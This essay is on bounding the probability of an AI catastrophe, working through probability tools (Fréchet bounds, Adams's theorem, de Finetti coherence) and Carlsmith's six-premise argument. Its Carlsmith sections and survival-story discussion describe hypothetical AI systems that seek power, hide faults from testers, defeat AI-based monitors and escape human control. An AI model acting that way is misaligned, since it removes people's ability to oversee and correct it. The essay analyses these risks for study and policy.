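# Bounding the probability of an AI catastrophe from the structure of the arguments

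## What a structural argument can say about an event that has never happened

People who study AI risk use "AI catastrophe" to mean an event in which AI causes human extinction, the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control over the future. No such event has happened, but researchers, officials and company heads still estimate its probability, commonly called p(doom). The estimates in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) range from below 0.01% to 25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, reports that there is no standard method for making such estimates. Each one reflects someone's judgment of how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to align with human purposes and how well institutions will cope.

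A more modest aim is to find upper and lower bounds on the probability by working out what a catastrophe would require and what would prevent it. Whether this is possible for an event without precedent depends on where probabilities come from.

Probabilities often come from counting. To estimate the chance that a driver will crash this year, an insurer looks at how often similar drivers crashed in the past. The set of past cases is the reference class, and choosing it takes judgment. A forty-year-old who drives a sports car in Leeds can be grouped with Leeds drivers, forty-year-olds or sports car owners, and each group has its own accident rate. Purely statistical tools cannot determine which rate is right for that one driver, as *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* notes, although they do better at predicting many drivers at once.

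A probability can also be a credence, which is a degree of belief. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.3 would think 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Credences can apply to single events, including events that have never occurred, and they obey the same arithmetic as frequencies. But obeying that arithmetic doesn't connect a credence to the world. Someone could have a credence of 0.3 in an alien landing next year without breaking any rule of probability, though the number would be unreasonable. Where a good reference class exists, its frequency supplies the connection. A structural argument is meant to supply it by analyzing how an event would have to come about, and so limiting its probability, without counting how often similar events have occurred.

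### Probabilities from shapes and mechanisms

The simplest case is a newly made die that nobody has thrown. Everybody agrees that its chance of landing on five is one in six. Experience with other dice may explain some of that confidence, but the number comes from the die's shape, because its six faces are alike in every respect that affects how it lands.

The belief that symmetry can determine probabilities is as old as probability theory, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's chapter *Indifference* dates to the seventeenth century. The traditional justification is a principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities when there is no reason to favor one over another. But the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. If the outcomes of a die roll are listed as "five" and "not five", the principle gives five a probability of one half rather than one sixth.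 North (2010), in *An Empirical Approach to Symmetry and Probability*, rejects the principle for reasons of this kind and argues that inferences from symmetry succeed, when they do, because of empirical facts.

The philosopher Michael Strevens works out what those facts might be in *Probability Out Of Determinism*. His main example is a wheel of fortune with equal red and black sections. If the starting speed of a spin completely determines where the wheel stops, then the possible speeds, lined up from slowest to fastest, form narrow alternating bands of speeds that give red and speeds that give black. Within any small stretch of speeds that covers several bands, half the speeds give red. Strevens calls this property microconstancy, and the proportion (here one half) the strike ratio. Nobody knows the distribution of speeds that a croupier actually produces, but as long as it is roughly flat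 from one band to its neighbor, about half the spins land on red. If a third of the sections were red instead, the same reasoning would give one third.

The result depends on the flatness condition. A croupier skilled enough to hit only red-producing speeds would break the result, and Strevens concedes that the mechanics of the wheel cannot rule out such a croupier. The argument therefore needs an assumption about people, but even a weak one yields a range. If, in each pair of neighboring bands, neither color gets more than 1.1 times as many spins as the other, the probability of red must lie between 1/2.1 and 1.1/2.1, or between about 47.6% and 52.4%. This bound requires no record of past spins and no theory of how croupiers behave.

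Strevens (2013) makes larger claims for this style of inference in *Tychomancy*. He argues that people carry a set of rules for inferring probabilities from the causal structure of things, that the rules are reliable, and that they have been important in science. His main example is the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's derivation of how velocities are distributed among the molecules of a gas. Maxwell derived the distribution apparently without using data, and Strevens argues that he inferred it from the dynamics of molecular collisions, much as anyone reasons about dice.

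In a review of *Tychomancy*, Howson (2013) doubts that ordinary people, let alone small children, use such elaborate rules, and complains that the book contains almost no proofs, though mathematicians from Poincaré onward have proved versions of the result for the wheel. More relevant here, Howson shows how easy it is to pick the wrong symmetry. Shifting a coin's center of gravity along its axis makes the coin lopsided but doesn't change the frequency of heads, and an ordinary coin flipped and caught in the hand has a slight bias however fast it spins. So we can get a probability from structure, but only if we know which features of the structure matter, and finding that out for the coin took a good deal of physics.

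Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons* applies this kind of reasoning to a person with a plan rather than to a wheel or a coin. A thief called Beppo, chased by the police, finds six plaster busts of Napoleon drying in a passage and pushes a stolen pearl into the only one that is still soft. He goes to prison for a year, and the busts go to buyers in and around London. After his release he tracks them down and smashes them one at a time. The first three are empty, and he has just smashed a fourth when Sherlock Holmes makes his calculation. Holmes does not know whether the fourth bust held the pearl. But nothing distinguished it from the two that are left, so there are two chances in three that the pearl is still missing and Beppo is still looking. One of those two busts is in Chiswick, in west London, and the other is in Reading. Holmes expects Beppo to try Chiswick first,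 and tells Inspector Lestrade that "the betting is exactly two to one" that a night's watch there will catch him.

Holmes reasons from the number of hiding places and a few premises about Beppo, without any records of comparable burglars. He assumes that Beppo cannot tell the busts apart, will stop when he has the pearl, and will burgle the nearer house first, and soon.

### The objection that AI has no such theory

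The best-known attack on probability estimates for AI catastrophe is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that acts on a probability must be able to explain it. They find three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic.

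An inductive estimate of an event's probability depends on a reference class, a set of similar past events. This works well enough for car accidents, where the choice of data might shift the estimate by 20%, a difference insurers can tolerate. For AI catastrophe, forecasters have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

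A deductive estimate follows from a model of the world. Such models are said to be rarely good enough, but asteroid impact is one exception among threats to human survival. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency depends on size, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests, together with a few assumptions from physics, indicate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together, these give a probability for a catastrophe nobody has ever observed. This method works because the system is purely physical. The course of AI depends on technological progress and governance, and there is no accepted way to model either.

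Some forecasters have tried to make a similar calculation for AI by assuming that a system as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain, and then estimating how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both steps far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation. Even with a perfect estimate, we would know only how much computation it takes to build the system, not whether people could control it.

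The remaining option is subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster's track record cannot justify these estimates, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters who habitually set the probability of rare events too high, although it can severely penalize those who set it too low. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which of them was better.

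This argument against point estimates is hard to rebut. But the asteroid exception implies that a lack of precedent doesn't by itself rule out an estimate. The asteroid calculation rests on a kind of theory we lack for AI, and how much theory we need depends on the question we are asking.

### Why a bound needs less theory

When the available assumptions don't support a single number, economists can settle for a range, a practice they call partial identification. Suppose a survey goes to 100 people, 80 reply, and 40 of those say yes. Concluding that half of the whole group would say yes requires assuming that the 20 who didn't reply resemble the rest. Without any assumption about them, the share must be between 40% (if all 20 would say no) and 60% (if all would say yes). *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes the econometrician Charles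 Manski on the principle behind this: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) adds that conclusions from weak assumptions can win wide agreement where those from strong ones provoke dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's political principle requires roughly this kind of widely acceptable conclusion.

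When we bound the probability of an event, the weak assumptions take the form of necessary or sufficient conditions. The event cannot happen without a necessary condition, so the condition's probability is an upper bound. A sufficient condition guarantees the event, but the event may also happen in other ways, so the condition's probability is a lower bound.

Holmes's stakeout illustrates both an upper and a lower bound. Suppose he is willing to watch the Chiswick house for a week. Beppo will come only if he is still looking for the pearl, and Holmes puts the chance of that at 2/3, so the chance of catching him there is at most 67%. This holds even if Holmes has badly misjudged how soon Beppo will move or how well Lestrade's men can hold him. The lower bound does depend on those judgments. If Holmes gives 90% to Beppo's coming on the first night, supposing he is still looking, and 90% to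 an arrest, supposing he comes, then the chance of a first-night arrest is 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 54%. An arrest later in the week could only add to that, so the chance of catching Beppo during the week is between 54% and 67%.

An AI catastrophe in which a system far more capable than people overpowers them can happen only if somebody builds such a system. Anyone who gives a 40% chance to somebody building one must give at most 40% to this kind of catastrophe, whatever they believe about controlling the system afterward. The limit does not apply to other kinds of catastrophe, such as one in which people use a weaker AI to make a plague. Similarly, anyone who gives 3% to one complete sequence of steps that ends in catastrophe must give at least 3% to catastrophe of any kind.

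Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, recommends bounding the probability from both sides. Arguments that AI will destroy humanity supply the lower bound, since each covers only some of the ways it might happen. The upper bound comes from what the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call survival stories, the ways in which humanity might avoid destruction by AI. If catastrophe requires every story on a list to fail, its probability can't exceed the probability that they all fail. Neither list has to be complete. Overlooking a way humanity could be destroyed makes the lower bound lower than it need be, and overlooking a way it could survive makes the upper bound higher, but the true probability stays between them. Dung also points out that if the lower bound comes out above the upper one, somebody has made a mistake.

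Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four survival stories: AI progress stalls for technical reasons, humanity bans the research, the systems turn out to have harmless goals, or people manage to detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each has an even chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Grossi (2025) observes in *What are the odds?* that there may be stories nobody has thought of. Adding one more at even odds halves the figure to about 3.1%, and adding four instead reduces it to 0.39%. He concludes that neither a number nor a range is likely to be defensible. Missing stories are a serious problem for a lower bound or a point estimate, but not for an upper bound, because both new figures are below 6.25%.

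Grossi's other calculation raises a more serious problem. Some methods of detecting dangerous AI rely on AI, and they work only if that AI has harmless goals. Once the third story has failed, those methods no longer work. Grossi therefore cuts the chance that detection succeeds from one half to one quarter, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 6.25% to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. So 6.25% was not a valid upper bound. The rule about necessary conditions still holds, but the even chance assigned to detection was wrong because it came from indifference and had no known mechanism to support it, as the wheel of fortune does.

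The objection from missing theory still applies, but now to the probabilities of the conditions. That can still be an improvement, because some conditions are easier to judge than catastrophe itself. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as performance on a benchmark or effects on the economy, because these events are neither unique nor rare and forecasters can build a track record on them. They would therefore allow a forecaster to estimate a necessary condition that is also a milestone. But they warn that the definition of a milestone matters. They agreed with the 96% probability that the forecasting site Metaculus gave to machines matching human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams in three subjects. In their view, that definition made the question nearly irrelevant to policy.

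### When a bound is worth having

A bound on a probability is useful when it excludes values that would change what someone should do, so its usefulness depends on the decision. A range of zero to 100% is always correct but excludes nothing. *The Economics of p(doom)* starts from the decision and examines how large a risk of catastrophe a benevolent planner should tolerate in return for the faster economic growth that advanced AI might bring.

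Suppose a government would restrict AI development only if the risk were above 1%. If it knew the risk was between 0.01% and 0.5%, it would not impose restrictions. If it knew the risk was between 2% and 40%, it would, even though that range is enormously wide. A range from 0.5% to 2% is much narrower, but the government couldn't decide from it because it includes values on both sides of 1%.

The threshold of 1% is plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think nobody should rely on such figures, agree that if an estimate of a 1% risk to billions of lives were well founded, governments would have reason to raise spending on prevention by orders of magnitude and to consider halting AI development. An upper bound would therefore have to be a small fraction of a percent to reassure anyone. Even a bound of 20%, which would surprise many pessimists, would still leave governments with every reason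 for alarm. A lower bound only has to exceed 1% or so to give governments reason to act, but it must rest on premises that a skeptic will accept.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that do good on balance even if the risk is negligible, and those policies can be justified without a bound on the probability of catastrophe. A bound matters for more burdensome policies, such as restrictions on the open release of AI models. The people restricted can fairly ask how high the risk has to be to justify the restriction, and why anyone thinks it is that high.

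## Stating the event and the rules for bounding its probability

A bound applies to one event, and people use the word "doom" for several. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that "doom" may mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe. Disempowerment means that nearly all humans lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. An existential catastrophe is extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. LeCun and Yampolskiy would disagree under any of these definitions, but a person who says 10% and another who says 20% may just mean different events. Anyone bounding the probability first has to specify the outcome, the deadline and the cause.

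### Outcome, deadline and cause

In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that regularly surveys AI researchers, asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on a newer AI Impacts survey from 2024, but other researchers have copied the 2023 survey's wording.

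The question covers two outcomes, extinction or disempowerment. An event that includes another is at least as probable, so a person who gives 10% to extinction must give at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment. A lower bound on the probability of extinction is therefore also a lower bound for the combined event, and an upper bound for the combined event is also an upper bound for extinction.

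Outcomes defined by deaths fit only partly into this order. Extinction would kill more than a billion people, so the probability that AI kills at least a billion is an upper bound on the probability that it causes extinction. But AI could disempower humanity without killing anyone, and a plague made with AI could kill a billion people and leave the survivors in charge. A modest bound on the probability of disempowerment therefore doesn't bound the probability of a billion deaths, or vice versa.

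Small changes in wording may matter too. The organizers of a public event at Harvard University adapted the AI Impacts question for their audience and added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded". The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The wording could explain some of the difference, but its effect can't be separated in the data from the effects of who attends such an event, having people choose a range instead of writing a number, and more than two years of AI progress.

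Deadlines nest as outcomes do, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of its survey question, one of them limited to the next hundred years. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, it reasons that a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance over all time. An upper bound for an earlier deadline may not hold for a later one, because risk accumulates.

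Suppose the risk is constant, so that each year has the same probability h of bringing a catastrophe if none has happened before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. The probability of a catastrophe within T years is therefore

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

| Yearly risk | By the end of 2070 (44 years) | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
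|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 36% | 63% | over 99.99% |

If the risk by the end of 2070 is at most 5%, the risk over the next thousand years could still be anything from zero to 100% without some premise about later years. A constant yearly risk of just under 0.12% satisfies the 5% bound but gives a 69% risk over a thousand years. The bound is also compatible with no risk at all after 2070, if people have learned to control AI by then, and with a nearly certain catastrophe in 2071.

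The researchers' answers don't seem to fit a constant yearly risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4% for a catastrophe within a hundred years (it calls this "extinction risk", though the survey's question also covered disempowerment). At a constant yearly risk, the probability would reach 79% within a thousand years. Yet the mean was only 16.2% among researchers who answered a version of the question with no deadline. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two versions. The researchers may believe that nearly all the danger falls within this century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

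The formula also assumes that we know h. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is zero and that it is 0.2%. The risk for the coming year is then 0.1%, as in the middle row of the table, but the risk over a thousand years is 43% instead of 63%. Each safe year makes zero risk more probable, so later years look safer than the first. This is an example of dependence, where learning about one event changes the probability of another.

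The statement of the event must also specify the cause, because a bound based on the difficulty of controlling AI does not cover a catastrophe in which people use an obedient system as a weapon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, then separately had each model choose the most likely primary cause from four categories, one of which was loss of control.

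The models' answers are weak evidence about the risk itself, but their format allows a small inference about the most likely cause. If a model puts the total probability of catastrophe at 10%, and every catastrophe has exactly one primary cause among the four, then the most likely cause accounts for at least a quarter of that total, so its probability is between 2.5% and 10%.

A fully stated event might be that, by the end of 2070, AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, either by escaping control or as a tool used by people. Few people could judge the probability of this event directly, so the usual approach is to break it into conditions and combine their probabilities.

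### Rules for "and" and "or"

The basic rule for several things all happening is the chain rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B if A is true. A third condition adds another factor, the probability of C given both A and B, and so on. Suppose a forecaster sees a 40% chance that somebody will build a system far more capable than people by 2070, a 20% chance that the system will escape control by then if it is built, and a 50% chance that the loss of control will be permanent if it escapes. The probability of all three is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4%.

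The chain rule is exact even when the conditions depend on one another, because each factor is the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones hold. People misapply it when they use an unconditional probability as one of the later factors. The same forecaster, asked how likely such a system is to escape control by 2070, should answer 8%, which already accounts for the 60% chance that nobody builds it. Multiplying that 8% by 40% would count that chance twice.

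A forecaster often has a probability for each condition but doesn't know how the conditions depend on one another. The chain rule then can't give a number, but the separate probabilities still limit the answer. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, shows why with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7, because their combined length exceeds the box's by that much, and by at most 0.8, the length of the shorter match. If the lengths are the probabilities of A and B, the overlap is the probability that both are true, which is between 70% and 80%. The part of the box that the matches cover is the probability of "A or B", which is between 90% and 100%.

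These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935. For any number of conditions they are as follows:

- The probability that all the conditions hold is at most the smallest of their probabilities. It is at least the sum of the probabilities minus one less than the number of conditions, or zero if that comes out negative.
- The probability that at least one condition holds is at least the largest of their probabilities, and at most their sum, or 100% if the sum is greater.

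No assumption about dependence can take the answer outside these limits, and some pattern of dependence reaches each of them.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* applies the two rules to models of AI risk. In a conjunctive model, several things must all be true for the disaster to happen. In a disjunctive model, any one of them is enough. Both are simplifications, since a real disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, B 40% and C 5%. The probability of "A and B" is between 0% and 40%, and the probability of "(A and B) or C" is between 5% and 45%.

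### From premises to a conclusion

The philosopher Ernest Adams applied the same arithmetic to arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, but premises are rarely certain, and doubt about them makes the conclusion less certain. Adams's result is that the improbability (1 minus the probability) of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the original proof to Patrick Suppes.

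In Edgington's example, a student reads a notice that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture. On the way, he meets Bright hurrying to an appointment elsewhere, so he concludes that Dullard is lecturing. If he is 99% sure of the notice and 99% sure that Bright isn't lecturing, he must be at least 98% sure of his conclusion.

The guarantee depends on the argument being valid. If Mary is 90% likely to get a higher mark than John in a test, and John is 80% likely to get a higher mark than Sue, then Mary must be at least 70% likely to get a higher mark than Sue. If the percentages are instead chances of winning tennis matches, they don't bound Mary's chance of beating Sue, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary. An argument about AI can have a similar gap that is easy to miss, and then no level of confidence in its premises is enough to bound the probability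 of its conclusion.

A valid argument with many premises can have an improbable conclusion even when each premise is probable. If ten premises each have a probability of 90%, their improbabilities add up to 100%, so the conclusion could have a probability of zero. In the extreme case of a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket will almost certainly lose, but the conclusion that no ticket will win is almost certainly false.

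Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that this worst case is logically possible whenever the argument needs every one of its premises. The worst case is less severe if the conclusion would still follow without some of them. They imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on every answer being right, but the conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats would still hold if up to 29 answers were wrong.

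A refined version of the theorem gives less weight to premises that have a substitute. For example, an argument might need one premise at 90%, plus either of two others at 80% each. Adding the improbabilities gives 10% + 20% + 20% = 50%, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 50%. The refined theorem counts each interchangeable premise at half weight, so the sum falls to 10% + 10% + 10% = 30% and the lower bound rises to 70%.

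Adams's theorem gives only a lower bound on the probability of an argument's conclusion. Showing that the premises of a valid argument for doom are improbable weakens that argument but doesn't put an upper limit on the risk, because catastrophe might happen in a way the argument doesn't mention. The smallest probability among the premises is an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe only if every kind of catastrophe requires that premise to be true.

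### De Finetti's theorem

The Fréchet bounds and Adams's theorem answer particular cases of a question the mathematician George Boole posed in 1854: given the probabilities of some events, what is the probability of another event connected with them? The mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave a general answer that starts from coherence. A set of probabilities is coherent if no combination of bets priced at those probabilities guarantees a loss for the person offering them.

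Suppose someone gives 10% to extinction but only 5% to extinction or disempowerment. That person would pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if humanity goes extinct, and would sell for 5 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if humanity is either extinct or disempowered. The two trades cost 5 cents at once, and no outcome recovers the money, because whenever the first ticket pays, so does the second. (Nobody would be around to collect after an extinction, but the prices are inconsistent all the same.)

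Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, proves de Finetti's theorem with little more than school mathematics. If the given probabilities are coherent, the possible values for the probability of any other event form a closed interval. No value is possible if they are incoherent, so calculating the bounds also reveals whether the given probabilities contradict each other.

The endpoints come from linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values of a quantity under constraints that involve only sums. The matches make a small example. With A at 90% and B at 80%, there are four possibilities, and the probability w that A and B are both true determines the others:

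- both true: w
- only A true: 0.9 − w
- only B true: 0.8 − w
- neither true: w − 0.7

None of these can be negative, so w must be between 0.7 and 0.8, as in the matchbox. This method's advantage is that any further judgment can be added as a constraint. A forecaster who is confident that the chance of both being false is at most 5% can add the condition that w − 0.7 is at most 0.05, which narrows the range for w to between 0.7 and 0.75.

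*Direct Algorithms for Checking Coherence and Making Inferences from Conditional Probability Assessments* (Walley, Pelessoni and Vicig) gives a larger example. Three football teams play one another once, and each match can end in a win, a draw or a loss, so there are 27 possible sets of results. A fan assigns a probability to each set and wants to know how likely team X is to win the tournament. The probabilities of the sets that guarantee victory for X add up to 32.5%, and those of the sets that allow it add up to 53%. The totals differ because five of the 27 sets leave X tied for first place, and goals or a random draw must settle those ties.

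The fan then roughly estimates X's chance of coming out ahead in those ties, putting it between 25% and 75% for one and between zero and 100% for another. Even these rough estimates narrow the range for X's victory to between about 40% and 49%. A forecaster who can't put a single number on some step toward catastrophe can still narrow the final range by ruling out the extremes for that step.

*The fundamental theorem of prevision*, by Lad, Dickey and Rahman, extends de Finetti's theorem so that all the inputs can be bounds or rankings instead of exact probabilities. The main practical limit is the number of combinations of conditions. Six true-or-false conditions make 64 combinations, which a computer handles instantly, but thirty make more than a billion.

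### What independence adds

Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe has six premises, and many other arguments about AI have about as many. Suppose a forecaster gives each premise a probability of 90%, without saying how the premises depend on one another. The Fréchet bounds put the probability that all six are true between 40% and 90%. The probability is 90% if the premises are either all true or all false. It is 40% if no two premises can be false together, because their six 10% chances of being false then add up to 60%.

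If the premises are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true never changes the probability of the others, the forecaster can multiply the six probabilities of 0.9 together and get 53%. The table also includes the calculation for six premises at 50% each and for a disjunctive argument with six possible causes of catastrophe at 5% each.

| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
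|---|---|---|---|
| All of six, at 90% each | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| All of six, at 50% each | 0% | 1.6% | 50% |
| At least one of six, at 5% each | 5% | 26% | 30% |

These ranges are wide, and they get wider as arguments get longer. The range is ten percentage points for two premises at 90% each and fifty for six. Wallmann and Kleiter's *Degradation in Probability Logic* finds the same effect in several standard forms of argument.

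Assuming independence reduces each range to a single number. With all six premises at 50%, that number is 1.6%, a thirty-second of the upper bound. To get 1.6%, a forecaster must believe that the sixth premise still has only a 50% chance even after the first five have turned out true. This is a strong claim about the world, even though 1.6% looks like a cautious result from someone who is unsure about everything. If fast progress in AI would make all six premises more likely, then each one that comes true is a reason to expect the next. Suppose the first premise has a probability of 50% and each later one has a probability of 80% given those before it. The chain rule gives 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 16%, ten times the figure under independence.

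This kind of dependence has the opposite effect on a disjunctive argument. If the six possible causes in the last row tend to occur together, the chance of at least one is lower than 26%, and it falls to 5% if they always occur together. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore make the estimated probability too low in a conjunctive argument for catastrophe and too high in a disjunctive one.

Adams and Levine treat independence as an inductive assumption, which needs support from experience and can't come from logic. They found valid arguments whose premises alone guarantee no probability for the conclusion, but whose conclusions become probable if the errors in the premises are independent. They call such arguments "deceptively deductive". An argument for or against AI catastrophe that multiplies six numbers may be of this kind, drawing most of its force from an unstated assumption of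 independence.

Engineers face the same problem when they rely on several safeguards. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to deploy. It requires evaluators to use the Fréchet bounds unless somebody has demonstrated that the safeguards fail independently. Srivastava illustrates the framework with an invented example, an AI agent that handles customer refunds, and has not yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

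If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both fail 2% of the time if the failures are independent. Without that assumption, the bounds allow anything from zero to 10%. The upper bound is the failure rate of the better safeguard, so adding the other one does not lower it. Evaluators can justify a lower figure by testing how often the second safeguard fails when the first has failed. If it fails in 30% of those cases, then by the chain rule both fail 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the time.

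## Estimating the routes to catastrophe step by step

The probability of any complete route to catastrophe is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. Anyone who can judge the steps of a route can calculate its probability with the chain rule. The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He divided one route into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

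### Carlsmith's six premises

The route depends on AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Their models of the world are accurate enough to represent what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system whose objectives differ from those its makers intended may seek power that nobody meant it to have.

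All six premises concern the period up to 2070. The last column of the table gives the probability that every premise up to that row is true.

| | Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
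| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total) | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He uses "incentives" broadly in premise 2. If people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer safe ones. Carlsmith's 20% doubt about this premise comes mostly from the possibility that collections of specialized tools, none of them an APS system, will do the valuable work just as well.

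Carlsmith found premise 3 harder to judge. An APS system counts as safe here if it avoids unintended power-seeking in the situations it would meet, even if its objectives are imperfect. Its makers can therefore also make it safe by limiting its abilities or controlling its surroundings. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many faults, but a system might hide its faults, and developers in a race might deploy one despite their doubts.

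The threshold in premise 4 is a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first and give people a warning and a strong reason to act, but he doubts that every developer would be careful enough. A trillion dollars of damage is still very far from the end of human control, so he gives premise 5 a probability of only 40%.

Carlsmith admits he had not thought much about premise 6, which is more a value judgment than a forecast. Bounding the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment doesn't require premise 6, and multiplying Carlsmith's figures for the other five premises gives 5.4%.

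In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had never considered the original figure stable, and his central estimate had moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Why the product is a lower bound

The 5% is the probability that all six premises are true, but catastrophe could also happen if some of them are false. Carlsmith points out that someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak, or a developer might accidentally release a system that nobody would have wanted to deploy. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like these. His figure also leaves out every catastrophe that doesn't center on power-seeking by AI, such as one in which AI gives the wrong people too much power.

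The forecaster Eli Lifland reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave its six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way at about 35 to 40%. The 30% is therefore a fairly close lower bound on his total, with other routes adding five to ten percentage points.

The bound can also be very loose. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar calculation in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He puts the chance that people build superintelligent agents at 90%, that ordinary training fails to align them at 30%, and that better methods also fail at 30%. He gives a 40% chance that humanity doesn't shut the systems down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that they can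 kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6%. But he also gives an 8% chance of catastrophe from deliberate misuse, as the MIRI researcher Max Harms notes in a reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Taking 2.6% as the blogger's total would therefore understate it by a factor of at least three.

These products are lower bounds only for people who accept the probabilities that go into them. A skeptic will accept a lower bound only if it uses the lowest probability a reasonable person could give each premise. Carlsmith's low-end figures for his premises gave a product of about 1%, and his high-end figures gave about 40%. A lower bound of 1% would give governments reason to act, but a single very low probability can make the product much smaller. One of Carlsmith's reviewers gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1%, so the product could not exceed 0.1% however confident that reviewer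 was of the other five.

### Adding other routes

Adding more routes can raise the lower bound. One is deliberate misuse, in which people use an obedient AI to make a weapon or seize power. This could happen even if premises 3 and 4 are both false. So could gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over work and decisions to AI because anyone who refuses falls behind, until they can no longer take back control. Each system could be doing what its owner wanted throughout. Harms thinks the blogger's five stages don't adequately cover this second route.

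An essay from July 2026, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, lists five families of bad outcomes: misuse, loss of control, concentration of power in a few people, a global shift toward authoritarian states, and a "hot mess" in which many things go wrong without one main cause. Only some versions of these outcomes lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. A thirty-year dictatorship in one country would be terrible, but it is neither of these, so its probability can't be included in the sum.

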